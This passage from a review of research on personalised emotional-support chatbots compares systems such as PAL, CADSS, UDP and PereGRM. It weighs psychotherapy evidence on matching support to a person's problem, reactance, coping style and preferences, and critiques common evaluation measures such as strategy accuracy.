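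| Model | Use of the persona | Strategy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | None | 27.72% |
| MISC | None | 31.34% |
| Hard Prompt | Pasted into the input | 34.24% |
| PAL with every α at 0 | Attention step | 34.25% |
| PAL | Attention step and weights | 34.51% |

Using the persona raised accuracy by about 6.5 points over Joint. Nearly all of that gain came from simply adding the persona to the model's input. PAL's attention step and weights together added only 0.27 points.

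It is less clear whether the gain comes from adapting to the individual. The extractor infers the persona from the seeker's messages, which Joint also receives, so the persona adds no new information about her. It may help by summarising those messages, since the model is small, with 90 million parameters. The length of the persona list may also show the model how much the seeker has revealed so far. Cheng and colleagues suggest that supporters should ask questions until they know enough about the seeker to offer advice. A long list would then favour suggestions, whatever it contained.

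Crowdworkers also compared the models in conversation. They acted out situations the researchers gave them, talked to two models each, and chose the better one. The table shows PAL's percentages of wins and losses, with ties left out.

| PAL against | Overall | Comforting | Suggestions | Exploring the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 52 to 16 | 50 to 32 | 54 to 32 | 42 to 44 |
| MISC | 44 to 28 | 62 to 24 | 42 to 42 | 46 to 42 |
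| PAL with every α at 0 | 40 to 28 | 44 to 42 | 46 to 38 | 58 to 32 |

Cheng and colleagues mark all three overall preferences for PAL as significant at the 5% level. They give only percentages, all even numbers, which suggests 50 conversations per comparison. If so, the preference for PAL over Joint is significant at that level in a two-sided sign test (26 wins to 8, p about 0.003), but the preferences over MISC (22 to 14, p about 0.24) and over PAL without its weights (20 to 14, p about 0.39) are not.

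The human evaluation didn't compare PAL with Hard Prompt in conversation, which would have been the most useful comparison. Its results therefore can't show whether PAL's method is better than pasting the persona into the input.

In one of the additional examples that Cheng and colleagues print, two friends shame a seeker for not giving more to charity, and her extracted persona includes the fact that the pandemic cut her income. PAL generates advice to talk to the friends, in case they are hurting her physically, and explain how little she earns. MISC generates a question about whether she could tell them how she feels. PAL's reply uses her low income, which is relevant, but physical harm appears in neither her description of the situation nor her persona. Cheng and colleagues call their additional examples cherry-picked, so they considered this one of PAL's best replies.

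### CADSS: a profile first, then a plan

Later systems handled the persona in a separate stage before choosing a strategy. *Simulating Human-Like Counseling* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presented a Chinese dataset, CPsDD, and a support system, CADSS.

Each of CPsDD's 68,136 conversations starts from a scenario with four fields: the person's group, their psychological problem, its cause and the focus of support. Of the 13 groups, parents are the most common and people addicted to drugs are the least common. Each conversation also has a path, which is the order of the supporter's strategies. The nine strategies differ from ESConv's and include guiding questions, comforting, and recommendations of books, films or music.

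Shi and colleagues started with 130 real counselling conversations, which experts had labelled with scenarios and paths. They combined the scenario fields at random into 200,000 scenarios and had three language models remove the implausible ones, leaving 135,000. For each scenario, GPT-4o proposed a path, with similar expert-reviewed conversations as examples. A model trained for the purpose wrote the conversation, and a second one revised it. GPT-4o then graded the results, and experts corrected some of the borderline cases.

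In this dataset, the strategies depend on who the person is, so a prisoner and a parent with the same anxiety can receive different paths. These differences are based on little human data, though. The 130 real conversations average ten for each of the 13 groups, and those ten also have to cover different problems and causes. Experts also revised GPT-4o's early conversations, but GPT-4o decided what suited a group in most of the dataset.

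CADSS divides the supporter's work among four components. The Profiler extracts features of the user from earlier messages. The Summarizer condenses the conversation and infers the user's emotion, intention and signs of distress. The Planner predicts the next strategy from the conversation and the profile, and the Supporter writes the reply. Unlike PAL's weights, the profile makes the choice of strategy depend on the user.

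Shi and colleagues removed components one at a time to see how strategy accuracy changed:

| Version of CADSS | CPsDD | ESConv |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.98% | 46.26% |
| Without the Summarizer | 80.91% | 45.64% |
| Without the Profiler | 79.68% | 45.57% |
| Without both | 79.75% | 45.53% |

The profile adds 1.3 points on CPsDD and 0.7 on ESConv. Shi and colleagues count about 14,600 supporter turns in ESConv and tested on a tenth of the data, so the 0.7-point gain comes to about ten turns and could easily be chance. The CPsDD test set is many times larger, so the gain there is probably real, but it is small given that GPT-4o used the user's group to choose the paths in that dataset.

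One possible explanation is that the Profiler receives the same messages as the Planner, so its output mostly repeats information the Planner already has. Another is that the next strategy depends much more on what the user has just said than on who they are. The Planner mattered more for the text of the replies. Without it, the BLEU-2 score fell from 26.5 to 13.8 on CPsDD and from 15.1 to 13.5 on ESConv.

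Shi and colleagues also recruited 50 students who had recently been in emotional distress. Each described a problem to three systems and voted for the best. CADSS received 31 votes for overall quality, GPT-4o 17 and an earlier persona-based system, CKPI, 2. These participants had real problems, unlike the crowdworkers who tested PAL. But the votes were almost even, at 18, 16 and 16, for understanding, the category closest to personalization. No student tried CADSS without the Profiler, so it is unclear from these votes whether the profile helped.

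A profile is more likely to add new information if it comes from outside the conversation. *MindTailor* (2026) uses the seeker's earlier social media posts for this reason. Its survey of related work lists several successors to PAL that extract a more consistent persona or adapt it during the conversation, and one that combines a rich user profile with external tools.

### Current state or lasting character?

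Some planners adapt to how the seeker is at the moment, which is easily confused with adapting to who they are. Li, Luo and colleagues, in *ESCA*, describe a planner with four inputs about the seeker's state:

- emotion intensity, from 1 to 5;
- trust in the supporter, also from 1 to 5;
- what the seeker is doing in the latest message, such as asking a question or stating an emotion;
- stage of change, from not yet considering a change, through preparing for one, to maintaining it.

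An attention step weights each input according to its relevance at that point in the conversation. In Li and colleagues' example, a seeker feels that a friend takes her for granted. At first, her emotion intensity is 4 and her trust is 3, and the supporter reassures her. The supporter gives advice later, when her intensity has fallen to 3, her trust has risen to 4, and she is preparing to act.

The supporter's strategy changes here even though the seeker is the same person throughout. Two people with opposite personalities would get the same strategy if their states matched. Of the four inputs, only the state of trust comes close to describing a relationship, and it was the hardest to label. The three language models that labelled ESConv for the study agreed less on trust (kappa of 0.33) than on the other inputs (0.55 to 0.60).

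Information about the seeker's state seems to improve planning, at least with simulated seekers. Before reinforcement learning, ESCA reached its goal in 44.6% of simulated conversations. When Li and colleagues replaced its planner with one that received only the conversation, the figure fell to 37.3%. A Llama model played the seekers and judged success. The difference is larger than any gain from the Profiler in CADSS, but the two studies used different measures, so the comparison doesn't show that state matters more than character.

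### Planners for different types of people

*Simulating Before Planning* (He and Liu, 2025) comes closest to choosing strategies by trait. The paper points out that researchers usually train and test planners with a single prompt for the simulated user, which produces much the same personality every time. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) still uses a similar prompt for ESConv, with a scene and the conversation so far but no separate field for personality.

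He and Liu created eight types of seeker by combining three traits: extravert or introvert, adventurous or conservative, and rational or neurotic. GPT-3.5 wrote detailed profiles for them, and GPT-4o-mini played both the seekers and the supporter. After each turn, GPT-3.5 rated the seeker's state ten times as "worse" (−1), "the same" (−0.5), "better" (0.1), "accepted" (1) or "solved" (1). A conversation succeeded if the average of the ten ratings passed 0.6 within ten turns. Ratings of "better" were therefore not enough on their own, and if four of the ten were "better", the other six had to be "accepted" or "solved".

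He and Liu tested two planners by other researchers, neither of which takes the type of user into account. ProCoT prompts a language model to plan, and PPDPP uses a small model trained to plan.

| Simulated seeker | Success with ProCoT | Success with PPDPP |
|---|---|---|
| Adventurous | 62.1% | 92.4% |
| Conservative | 35.9% | 56.3% |
| Extravert | 72.7% | 87.9% |
| Introvert | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| Rational | 64.6% | 89.2% |
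| Neurotic | 33.8% | 60.0% |

The average gap within each pair was 34.9 points for ProCoT and 30.8 for PPDPP. He and Liu conclude that the planners fail to adapt their strategies, but some seekers may be harder to help with any strategy. The design makes this likely, since He and Liu chose openness to represent how willing a seeker is to accept suggestions. In their parallel test on persuading people to give to charity, ProCoT succeeded with 77.5% of "compassionate" users and 37.5% of "rejective" ones, but users instructed to be rejective will give less often however well the planner adapts.

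Suppose that opening with reassurance works for 90% of extraverts and 50% of introverts, while opening with questions works for 80% of extraverts and 40% of introverts. Introverts do worse either way, but reassurance is the better choice for both groups, so a planner gains nothing by telling them apart. If questions worked for 60% of introverts, the planner should open with questions for them. Success rates for each type under one planner can't distinguish these cases, so one would need to compare the strategies within each type.

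He and Liu's planner, UDP, has three stages. First, it uses a diffusion model, which learns to recover data from noise, to infer the user's persona during the conversation. It starts with an uncertain picture of the user and refines it. Next, it predicts how this user would react to each strategy, using a method that draws on the Brownian bridge, a mathematical description of a random path between two fixed points. Finally, it chooses a strategy based on the conversation, the inferred persona and the predicted reactions. Training begins with all types of user and gradually concentrates on the harder ones.

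UDP clearly conditions its choice of strategy on the user, and He and Liu report that it improved results across different personas. But the training and test profiles come from the same eight types. A simulated introvert, prompted to behave like one, is also easier to recognise than a reserved person who happens to be talkative in one conversation. Three annotators found that the simulated seekers matched their assigned extraversion in 85% of cases and their assigned neuroticism in 98%, which is more consistent than real people are likely to be.

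### PersonaEmp: users with a history

In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took their users from real chat histories instead. They are not the team behind AugESC. Their dataset, PersonaEmp, draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. An earlier project had extracted "memories" from these conversations, such as events in the user's life or things they liked. Zheng and colleagues kept 2,780 users whose memories included personal and emotional material, with an average of 3.9 memories each.

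PersonaEmp uses real user histories, but a language model wrote its 5,463 requests for help. The model inferred a persona from each user's memories, then invented a situation and a message in which that user might ask for emotional support or for help with a delicate social matter. For example, one user is shy, dislikes sport, and loves music, astronomy and a small group of close friends. In the message invented for this user, a cousin keeps asking to meet and the user feels bad about refusing.

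Zheng and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rate each user as low, medium or high on the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). GPT-5.4 gave the same rating in 84% of cases and never rated a user low where DeepSeek-V4-Flash had rated them high, or the reverse. This shows that the two models interpret a profile similarly, but it doesn't show that a few chat memories can be used to judge someone's personality accurately.

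Zheng and colleagues used Big Five ratings mainly to create a harder test. They grouped users with similar ratings and kept one group of 244 users out of training. If a model does well with this group, what it learned carries over to personalities it wasn't trained on. The model that writes the replies never receives the ratings or the written persona, so it has to infer what the user is like from the memories and the message alone.

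### PereGRM: criteria written for each user

The training method, PereGRM, works through the reward. For every reply, a judge model receives the user's memories, persona and situation, and scores three dimensions:

- Resonation is how well the reply understands this user's emotions and needs.
- Expression is how well its strategy and style suit this user.
- Reception is how supportive the reply would feel to this user.

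Before scoring a dimension, the judge writes criteria for each case. For the shy user, an Expression criterion might require the reply to respect the wish for a small circle and not urge more socializing. For an outgoing user with the same cousin, the judge could write the opposite. CARE also generates new criteria, but it changes them for each turn of the conversation, while PereGRM changes them for each person.

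The judge's scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is their harmonic mean:

reward = 3 ÷ (1/Resonation + 1/Expression + 1/Reception)

Because the reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores, high scores on some dimensions can't easily make up for a low score on another. A reply that understands the user perfectly but comes across as intrusive therefore gets a low reward. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 give 3 ÷ (1.25 + 1.25 + 5), or 0.4, while their ordinary average is 0.6. Raising one of the 0.8s to 1 lifts the reward only to 0.41, but raising the 0.2 to 0.4 lifts it to 0.6.

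PereGRM also subtracts a penalty for incoherent or padded replies. Each set of criteria may emphasize something different, so one version has the judge write new criteria and score with them eight times, then averages the scores.

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model. To test it, the Qwen model that had supplied the training rewards and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each scored replies from 1 to 5 on criteria that DeepSeek had written in advance. The table gives the average across the three dimensions. PERM, a similar method, trains for empathy without information about the user, and RLPA trains a model to suit user preferences in general.

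| Method | Qwen judge, random users | Qwen judge, unseen personalities | DeepSeek judge, random users | DeepSeek judge, unseen personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.73 | 3.64 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| PERM | 4.24 | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| RLPA | 4.41 | 4.19 | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| PereGRM, one round | 4.38 | 4.34 | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| PereGRM, eight rounds | 4.53 | 4.44 | 3.58 | 3.38 |

With eight rounds, PereGRM ranks first in every column, and the order is the same under the second judge. With one round, it falls just behind RLPA for random users under the Qwen judge. Its lead also shrinks in the hardest test, unseen personalities under the DeepSeek judge, where it gained 0.56 points over the original model and PERM, which was trained without any information about the user, gained 0.40. Much of the improvement there seems to come from better general empathy.

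Another experiment varied the memories PereGRM was given. For unseen personalities, it scored 4.34 with the user's own memories, 4.20 with none and 3.47 with somebody else's. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses memories to adapt its strategies. It clearly uses them, but the right memories added only 0.14 points. The large drop with the wrong ones could come from false statements about the user's life, such as condolences for someone else's dog, and such mistakes are weak evidence about strategy.

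We can't tell this from the scores, because Expression combines strategy with style and nobody labelled the strategies in the replies. In one printed example, someone has dismissed the user's restaurant experience. The original model opens by saying it is sorry, while the trained one opens with "It's completely valid to feel frustrated when your experience is dismissed" and then lists the skills the user gained. Zheng and colleagues connect this opening to the user's strong self-esteem, but it would suit almost anyone in that position.

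The Reception part of the reward may also work against some users. Under its instructions, the judge assesses whether the reply makes this user feel "a genuine desire to reply and share more". For a lonely user, the best reply might persuade them to end the chat and call a friend. A judge that followed the instructions closely could mark that reply down.

### Did any real users rate the replies?

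For PersonaEmp, the people whose chats Zheng and colleagues used never saw a reply. Instead, three trained annotators rated 30 cases on the users' behalf. Their rankings hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.12. Human and model scores correlated more strongly, at 0.38 for Qwen and 0.49 for DeepSeek, but these figures are hard to interpret when the annotators agreed so little among themselves.

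Ye and colleagues had users rate their own conversations. From more than 600 applicants, they selected 50 psychologically stable people who had a personal problem to discuss. Each participant talked to five general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for at least ten turns, without knowing which was which. One of the ten rating questions was about how well the model had adapted its strategy to the participant. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 183 conversations left.

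These ratings show how much an outsider misses without knowing the user. Ye and colleagues had four language models judge the same conversations, then compared the models' scores for adaptive strategy with the participants' scores.

| Judge | Conversation only | With the user's profile | With profile and inferred thoughts and feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
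| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Every judge's ratings came closer to the participants' own when the judge had more information about each participant. Even the highest correlation, 0.46, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the participants' ratings.

Ye and colleagues then used the best of these judges to assess 20 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, in conversations with 100 simulated users. They found that the models were good at empathy in general but consistently failed to tailor their support to the individual. This finding depends on the simulated users, whereas the 183 ratings come from people who had received the support. But these people compared different models, not the same model with and without knowledge of who they were, so their ratings can't show whether choosing a strategy to suit the user improved the support.

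## Do different people need different support strategies?

Choosing a strategy for the individual user can help only if different strategies work best for different kinds of people, which means there must be an interaction between strategy and person. It isn't enough that some people are harder to comfort, as He and Liu's simulated introverts were.

Psychologists have studied for decades whether different people benefit from different kinds of human support and psychotherapy. Some of their evidence concerns the person's character, but an influential theory of support focuses on the person's problem.

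### Matching support to the problem

In 1990, the psychologist Carolyn Cutrona proposed a model of optimal matching, in which the type of support that best prevents later harm to physical or mental health depends on the kind of stressful event. One important feature is whether the person can control the event. A student who is failing a course can still change how she studies, so information and advice may help her. If her grandfather has died, she can't change what happened, and emotional support is more useful.

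According to the National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, stress harms health partly because people cope with it badly, so support should help only as far as it improves the kind of coping that the particular stressor requires.

Forsythe and Compas (1987) had found a similar pattern in how people cope on their own. After major life events, people had more psychological symptoms when their coping didn't fit their view of the event, for example when they tried to change something they considered uncontrollable. Fit made no difference for daily hassles, and much of what people bring to a support chat is closer to a hassle than to a major life event.

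Tests with married couples produced only limited evidence for the model. In one test, 60 people told their spouses about stressful events, and observers rated how controllable the events were. Of five types of support, people judged only information differently depending on how controllable the event was.

Wang and colleagues apply Cutrona's model to AI dialogue. They recommend validation and emotional support when stress is acute or uncontrollable. They recommend additional strategies for someone who keeps going over the same worry, because repeated reassurance can prolong depressive rumination.

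A system could follow this advice without knowing anything about the seeker's personality, but it would need to know more about the problem than the category chosen from ESConv's menu. "Job crisis", for example, covers both a man who has lost his job and one who could still keep it by talking to his manager. Individual differences matter here mainly in how people see their own situation. Two people facing the same redundancy may disagree about whether they can do anything about it, and a supporter can ask the seeker what they think.

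### Directive therapists and reactant clients

The strongest reported evidence for matching help to personality concerns reactance, the tendency to resist perceived threats to one's freedom. A directive therapist, who sets the pace, assigns tasks and tells the client what needs to change, may provoke a reactant client. In *Resistance/Reactance Level*, Beutler, Harwood and colleagues (2011) describe Ray, a 34-year-old cocaine user whose lawyer sent him to treatment. Ray spent two sessions in sullen silence and either skipped his homework or did it obviously wrong. For clients like him, they recommend a slow, nondirective approach or paradoxical advice, such as telling them not to reveal more than they want to.

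In a meta-analysis of 12 comparisons with 1,102 patients, Beutler and colleagues found that reactant patients did better with less directive treatment and compliant patients with more directive treatment. The average effect of a good fit was 0.82 standard deviations (d = 0.82). If we read this as a difference between two groups, about 79% of the well-matched patients did better than the average badly matched one. An update, *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, found d = 0.79 in 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients. The update has only one more study and about 100 more patients, so the two analyses probably share most of their evidence.

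Choosing a strategy for the individual user depends on this kind of interaction. *Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network*, a study from Argentina, notes no conclusive direct link between reactance and outcome. Reactant patients therefore don't simply do worse regardless of what the therapist does.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Beutler and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.86 for their average, but their intervals look far too narrow. For one trial with 62 patients, they report an effect of 0.14 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.17. The usual formula for two groups of equal size gives an interval from about −0.36 to 0.64.

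The largest effects also tend to come from the designs that provide the weakest evidence about cause. Most of the trials randomly assigned patients to treatments, but not to how directive their therapist was. A therapist may become more forceful because a defiant patient has started drinking again, and the case would then count as a bad match with a bad outcome even if the forcefulness did no harm. The four comparisons that measured how directive individual therapists were have an average effect of 1.05, weighted by number of patients. Six others measured each patient's resistance but used an indirect measure of directiveness, usually the type of treatment, such as behaviour therapy or nondirective therapy. Their average is 0.73, which is probably a better estimate of what matching achieves.

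In two further trials, a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder counted as a sign of high resistance. Every patient had the diagnosis, so there were no compliant patients for comparison. Four of the 12 comparisons, with more than half of the patients, come from work by the same two researchers connected with Project MATCH, a large trial of treatments for alcohol problems. Three of these four each have 138 to 140 patients, so the analysis may count some people more than once.

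Even a true effect of 0.73 might be smaller in a support chat. The therapy trials compared whole treatments that differed sharply, whereas under ESConv's definition of Providing Suggestions, supporters should already avoid telling seekers what to do. "Have you thought of talking to a friend?" is only mildly directive, so a reactant person may have little to resist. The patients in the trials also had clinical problems and saw a therapist repeatedly. Most of the trials measured resistance with tests or ratings, but a chatbot would have to guess it from a few messages.

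### Coping style and the missing insight skills

Therapists also distinguish between people who deal with difficulties by looking inward (internalizers) and those who act them out or look outward (externalizers). *Coping Style* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011) combined 12 studies with 1,291 patients and found an average effect of d = 0.55 in favour of fitting the focus of therapy to this style. A later update with 18 studies found an effect of 0.60. Externalizers generally did better when therapy focused on symptoms, and internalizers when it focused on insight into themselves.

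ESConv's strategies cover only half of this match because the dataset leaves out Hill's insight stage, so it has no label for offering someone a new explanation of their own behaviour. A model could correctly classify a seeker as an internalizer and still have no strategy for the kind of help that the therapy research recommends. It could choose Reflection of Feelings, but that strategy names a feeling without explaining where it comes from.

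*A new therapy for each patient* (2018), an overview from an American Psychological Association task force, lists nine characteristics to which therapists can adapt their work. They include reactance, coping style, culture, attachment style and the client's stage of change, but none is a dimension of general personality such as extraversion. The evidence for some of the nine is thin. For example, *Adult attachment as a predictor and moderator of psychotherapy outcome* (2018) reports only preliminary evidence that people with low attachment security may do better in therapy that focuses on close relationships.

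### Asking people what they want

The list also includes the client's own preferences, which a system could learn without inferring any trait. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) combined 53 studies with over 16,000 clients. Those who got the treatment or conditions they preferred had somewhat better outcomes than those who didn't (d = 0.28), and fewer of them dropped out (odds ratio 1.79). At that ratio, if 20% of clients who got their preference dropped out, about 31% of the others would.

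The effect of accommodating clients' preferences on outcomes is about a third of the reported effect for reactance, but the estimate comes from far more clients. Preferences can be specific. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* describes the Cooper-Norcross Inventory of Preferences, which asks clients whether they want the therapist or themselves to lead, how much emotional intensity they want, and whether they prefer warm support or focused challenge. A chatbot could ask whether the seeker wants ideas or just wants to talk. The answer may change during a conversation, which would make a stored profile out of date.

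What people prefer and what helps them can still differ. Someone who avoids every difficult subject may prefer a supporter who never raises one.

### Can a model tell what someone is like?

To match a strategy to a person's trait, a system must first identify the trait correctly. *From Personas to Talks* examined whether language models can infer stable traits from short descriptions of people. It used GPT-4o-mini to make a persona card for each seeker from ESConv and two collections of Reddit posts. Each card contained the person's problem, a short description and, where known, their age, gender and occupation.

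A language model then wrote a description of each trait, added it to the card, and predicted this person's answers to two psychological inventories. One was the HEXACO-60, which measures six dimensions of personality: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The other was the Communication Styles Inventory, which covers habits such as expressiveness, preciseness and asking questions.

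In human studies, some dimensions of the two inventories are correlated. For example, extraverts tend to be expressive, and conscientious people tend to be precise. GPT-4o-mini's answers for the ESConv personas showed similar links, with correlations of 0.54 between extraversion and expressiveness, 0.47 between openness and questioning, and 0.34 between conscientiousness and preciseness. Some results from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model did not match the expected pattern. The paper concludes that language models can infer stable traits.

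But the correlations would look the same if the model had scored everyone wrongly. For example, a card might describe a 45-year-old accountant who is worried about his divorce. If the model inferred from his job that he is reserved, it would give him low scores for both extraversion and expressiveness. The two inventories would then agree, as psychology predicts, even if he is actually outgoing and expressive.

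A simple model makes this clearer. Let G be the language model's guess about a trait, and let each inventory score be that guess plus some random error, with the same variance for both:

A = G + e₁ and B = G + e₂

correlation of A and B = Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(e))

The person's actual trait doesn't appear in the formula. If the guesses vary as much as the errors do, the correlation is 0.5, however accurate the guesses are. Agreement between the inventories therefore shows that the model has learned which traits usually go together. To check whether the model inferred a person's traits correctly, researchers would need to compare its scores with those from an inventory the seekers completed themselves. ESConv's surveys didn't collect trait scores, and *From Personas to Talks* acknowledges that its inferred personas may be inaccurate for real people.

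In another experiment in the paper, the researchers expanded 1,000 short persona descriptions, such as one of a fearless athlete, and measured their traits with the same inventories. They had language models write support conversations with these characters as seekers, then extracted new personas from the conversations and measured those. Four of the six personality dimensions stayed about the same, but the characters became more emotional and less extraverted, which suggests a specific error that support systems may also make.

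The paper attributes this to the situation, since people with an emotional problem sound more emotional and less outgoing. These characters were invented, but it is also easy to mistake a real person's temporary state for their personality. A cheerful woman may sound anxious and withdrawn after a bad week, and a system that stores this as her personality would keep treating her that way after she has recovered.

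### Do traits change the choice of strategy?

*From Personas to Talks* also tested whether traits affect which strategies a model uses. Each language model received an ESConv conversation and wrote a later one between the same two people. In one condition, the model also received the seeker's personality and communication scores. The table shows how adding these scores changed the supporter's use of each strategy.

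| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.5% to 27.2% | 27.3% to 33.1% | 12.3% to 12.7% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 10.6% to 3.6% | 1.0% to 0.7% | 7.6% to 6.5% |
| Reflection of Feelings | 11.3% to 11.8% | 18.2% to 21.2% | 18.1% to 18.4% |
| Self-disclosure | 10.6% to 2.6% | 14.0% to 2.2% | 9.9% to 7.7% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | 21.1% to 29.7% | 17.4% to 19.3% | 18.9% to 21.4% |
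| Providing Suggestions | 14.3% to 16.9% | 15.4% to 19.0% | 13.4% to 13.3% |
| Information | 4.9% to 0.8% | 6.8% to 4.5% | 4.3% to 2.5% |
| Others | 10.9% to 8.5% | 0.0% to 0.0% | 15.6% to 17.4% |

With the scores, the first two models asked more questions, gave more reassurance and almost stopped using Self-disclosure. The paper calls this compelling evidence that traits influence the use of strategies.

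These are averages over all seekers, and a model can adapt to individuals without changing the average. Suppose a model without trait scores asks everyone questions in 25% of its messages. With the scores, it raises this to 40% for introverts and lowers it to 10% for extraverts. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is still 25%. Conversely, an overall rise from 16.5% to 27.2% could mean that the model asks everyone more questions, regardless of their scores.

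The added text may have caused this general shift by drawing the model's attention to the seeker, which would also explain why the supporter talked less about itself. In another test with GPT-4o-mini, personality scores alone and communication scores alone produced almost the same strategy shares, with questions at 27.8% and 27.2%. The paper attributes this to the correlation between the two inventories, but the shares would also be similar if any block of psychological scores had the same effect. A better test would give the model another seeker's scores. If the strategies changed just as much, the model would be reacting to the presence of scores rather than to this seeker's particular scores.

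Ten undergraduates compared 50 pairs of these conversations. Overall, they preferred the version with traits 39% of the time and the version without 34% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gaps for comforting and suggestions were similar. Even if all ten had judged every pair, giving 195 wins and 170 losses, a gap of this size could easily be chance (p about 0.2). The large change in strategies therefore brought no clear improvement in the judgments of these readers, who weren't in distress themselves.

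### Does using the persona go with better ratings?

In the ESConv analysis behind PAL, Cheng and colleagues found that seekers tended to give better ratings when the supporter's messages were closer to the seeker's persona. They measured closeness by converting the messages and the persona into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then calculating how similar the lists were. A second way of representing the sentences gave similar results.

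The trend lines probably make this link look stronger than it is. Cheng and colleagues seem to have plotted the average similarity at each rating level, because they compare PAL's replies with the mean for conversations that scored 5 for empathy. Averaging removes most of the variation between conversations, so with enough conversations at each level, the five averages can lie close to a straight line even though a correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of that variation. A trend through such averages doesn't show how well similarity predicts any one seeker's rating.

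Staying on the subject raises the similarity by itself, and engagement is another likely confound. A seeker who trusts the supporter writes more and reveals more, which gives the extractor more facts and the supporter more to respond to. She may also rate the conversation highly because she enjoyed it. Her engagement would then explain both the similarity and the good ratings, and mentioning more facts to a bored seeker would not help. Cheng and colleagues describe no adjustment for conversation length or for how much the seeker disclosed.

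The ratings also have problems, since ESConv's filter favoured conversations in which the intensity of the seeker's emotion had fallen, and its creators revised some of the final ratings. If mentioning the persona did cause better ratings, this would support putting facts about the seeker into the reply, but it wouldn't show that a pharmacy student and a plumber need different strategies.

### Real trait scores, but a different task

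*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a Big Five questionnaire to measure the traits of 26 people rather than inferring them. Each participant then planned a trip to Turkey, chose a smartphone, and checked claims about a detox diet with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant was GPT-4.1, instructed to use an extraverted, a conscientious or a neutral style. Each participant encountered a different style in each task, and the pairing of styles with tasks varied between participants. They didn't learn what the styles were until the end.

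After correction for multiple tests, neither the participants' extraversion nor their conscientiousness was linked to the number of turns, the number of questions, the length of the conversation or the share of words that the user wrote. The result closest to significance was that extraverts wrote slightly longer messages (p = 0.085). So a system that tracks only how much someone writes or asks would have little basis for guessing these traits.

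With 26 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, even without any correction. The study would usually miss a real correlation of 0.3, so it rules out a strong link but not a weaker one.

Participants' traits did seem to matter for how they judged the assistant. On a measure of trust and willingness to delegate, people who were more extraverted than conscientious tended to favour the extraverted assistant, while those who were more conscientious than extraverted tended to favour the conscientious one (p = 0.019). Overall ratings showed a similar pattern, but it was not significant (p = 0.098).

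This result is an interaction between person and style, measured with people's own trait scores, and in that respect it is better evidence than the model-written inventories. But it is a single result from a small exploratory study of mostly male, computing-oriented young people. The outcome was trust, and people can trust a chatbot that hasn't helped them.

The task mattered as well. Average trust and delegation ratings were highest for the extraverted assistant in travel planning, the neutral one in shopping and the conscientious one in the health task, and this interaction was also significant (p = 0.037). Participants liked follow-up questions when planning a holiday, but some found them tiresome when they wanted a quick phone recommendation. This resembles Cutrona's idea that the situation determines which help is useful.

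Abukar and colleagues varied the assistant's style, not its support strategies, and no participant came to it in distress. Someone who wants a brisk answer about phones may want a patient listener after a bereavement. The result therefore gives no reason to prescribe particular strategies for introverts or extraverts. Participants strongly favoured choosing the assistant's style themselves (average rating 6.19) and rated automatic adaptation almost as highly (6.08).

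## What do the usual evaluations measure?

A good score means different things in different evaluations. The easiest ones to run compare a model's output with what an ESConv supporter did at the same point in the dialogue. Ones that take more work have the model talk with a simulated seeker or a counsellor, or have readers choose between its replies and a person's.

### Strategy accuracy

A program that labels every message "Question" would match the human supporter on 3,109 of the 14,855 messages in the first version of ESConv, or 20.9%. A program that picks labels at random, in proportion to their frequency in ESConv, would match on about 15%. PAL's accuracy of 34.5% is only about 14 points higher than that of the first program, which ignores the seeker.

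The average F1 score is low for this kind of guessing. The program that always answers Question scores 0.35 on that label and 0 on the other seven, for an average of 0.04. But F1 and accuracy both count only the human supporter's label as correct, although several strategies may be acceptable at one turn.

Suppose that three strategies would always help equally and that the supporter picks one of them at random. A model that always chooses one of the three would match the supporter 33% of the time on average, and no model could reliably do better. Another model might also score 33% by matching the supporter on a third of the turns, but give hasty advice on all the others. Interpreting such a score requires knowing how often a second trained supporter, reading the same conversation, would choose the same label as the first.

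Tan, Xiong and colleagues, in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, object to reference answers in general because one reply can't represent all the valid ones, and the reply in the dataset may not be the best support available. Bai and colleagues' results fit this objection. One model almost never matched the human strategies, but raters found it more comforting than a model that matched them far more often.

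### The drinking friend

Even a correct label doesn't fully determine what a message says. In the chat about the friend who drinks all day, one message from Liu and colleagues' trained model is labeled Affirmation and Reassurance and endorses cutting the friend off.

The label Affirmation and Reassurance loosely fits the model's message, because the message backs the seeker's resolve. If a human supporter had chosen the same strategy at that point, strategy accuracy would count the model as correct, even if the human had written that the seeker has been a loyal friend for staying this long, which affirms the seeker without settling the future of the friendship. A question about whether anyone has talked to the friend about the drinking would count as wrong, though it might have been the best of the three replies.

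Cutting the friend off may be sensible if he becomes violent when he drinks, but it may be a mistake if the seeker is the only person he still talks to. Whether the message is good depends on such facts and on whether the supporter asked about them.

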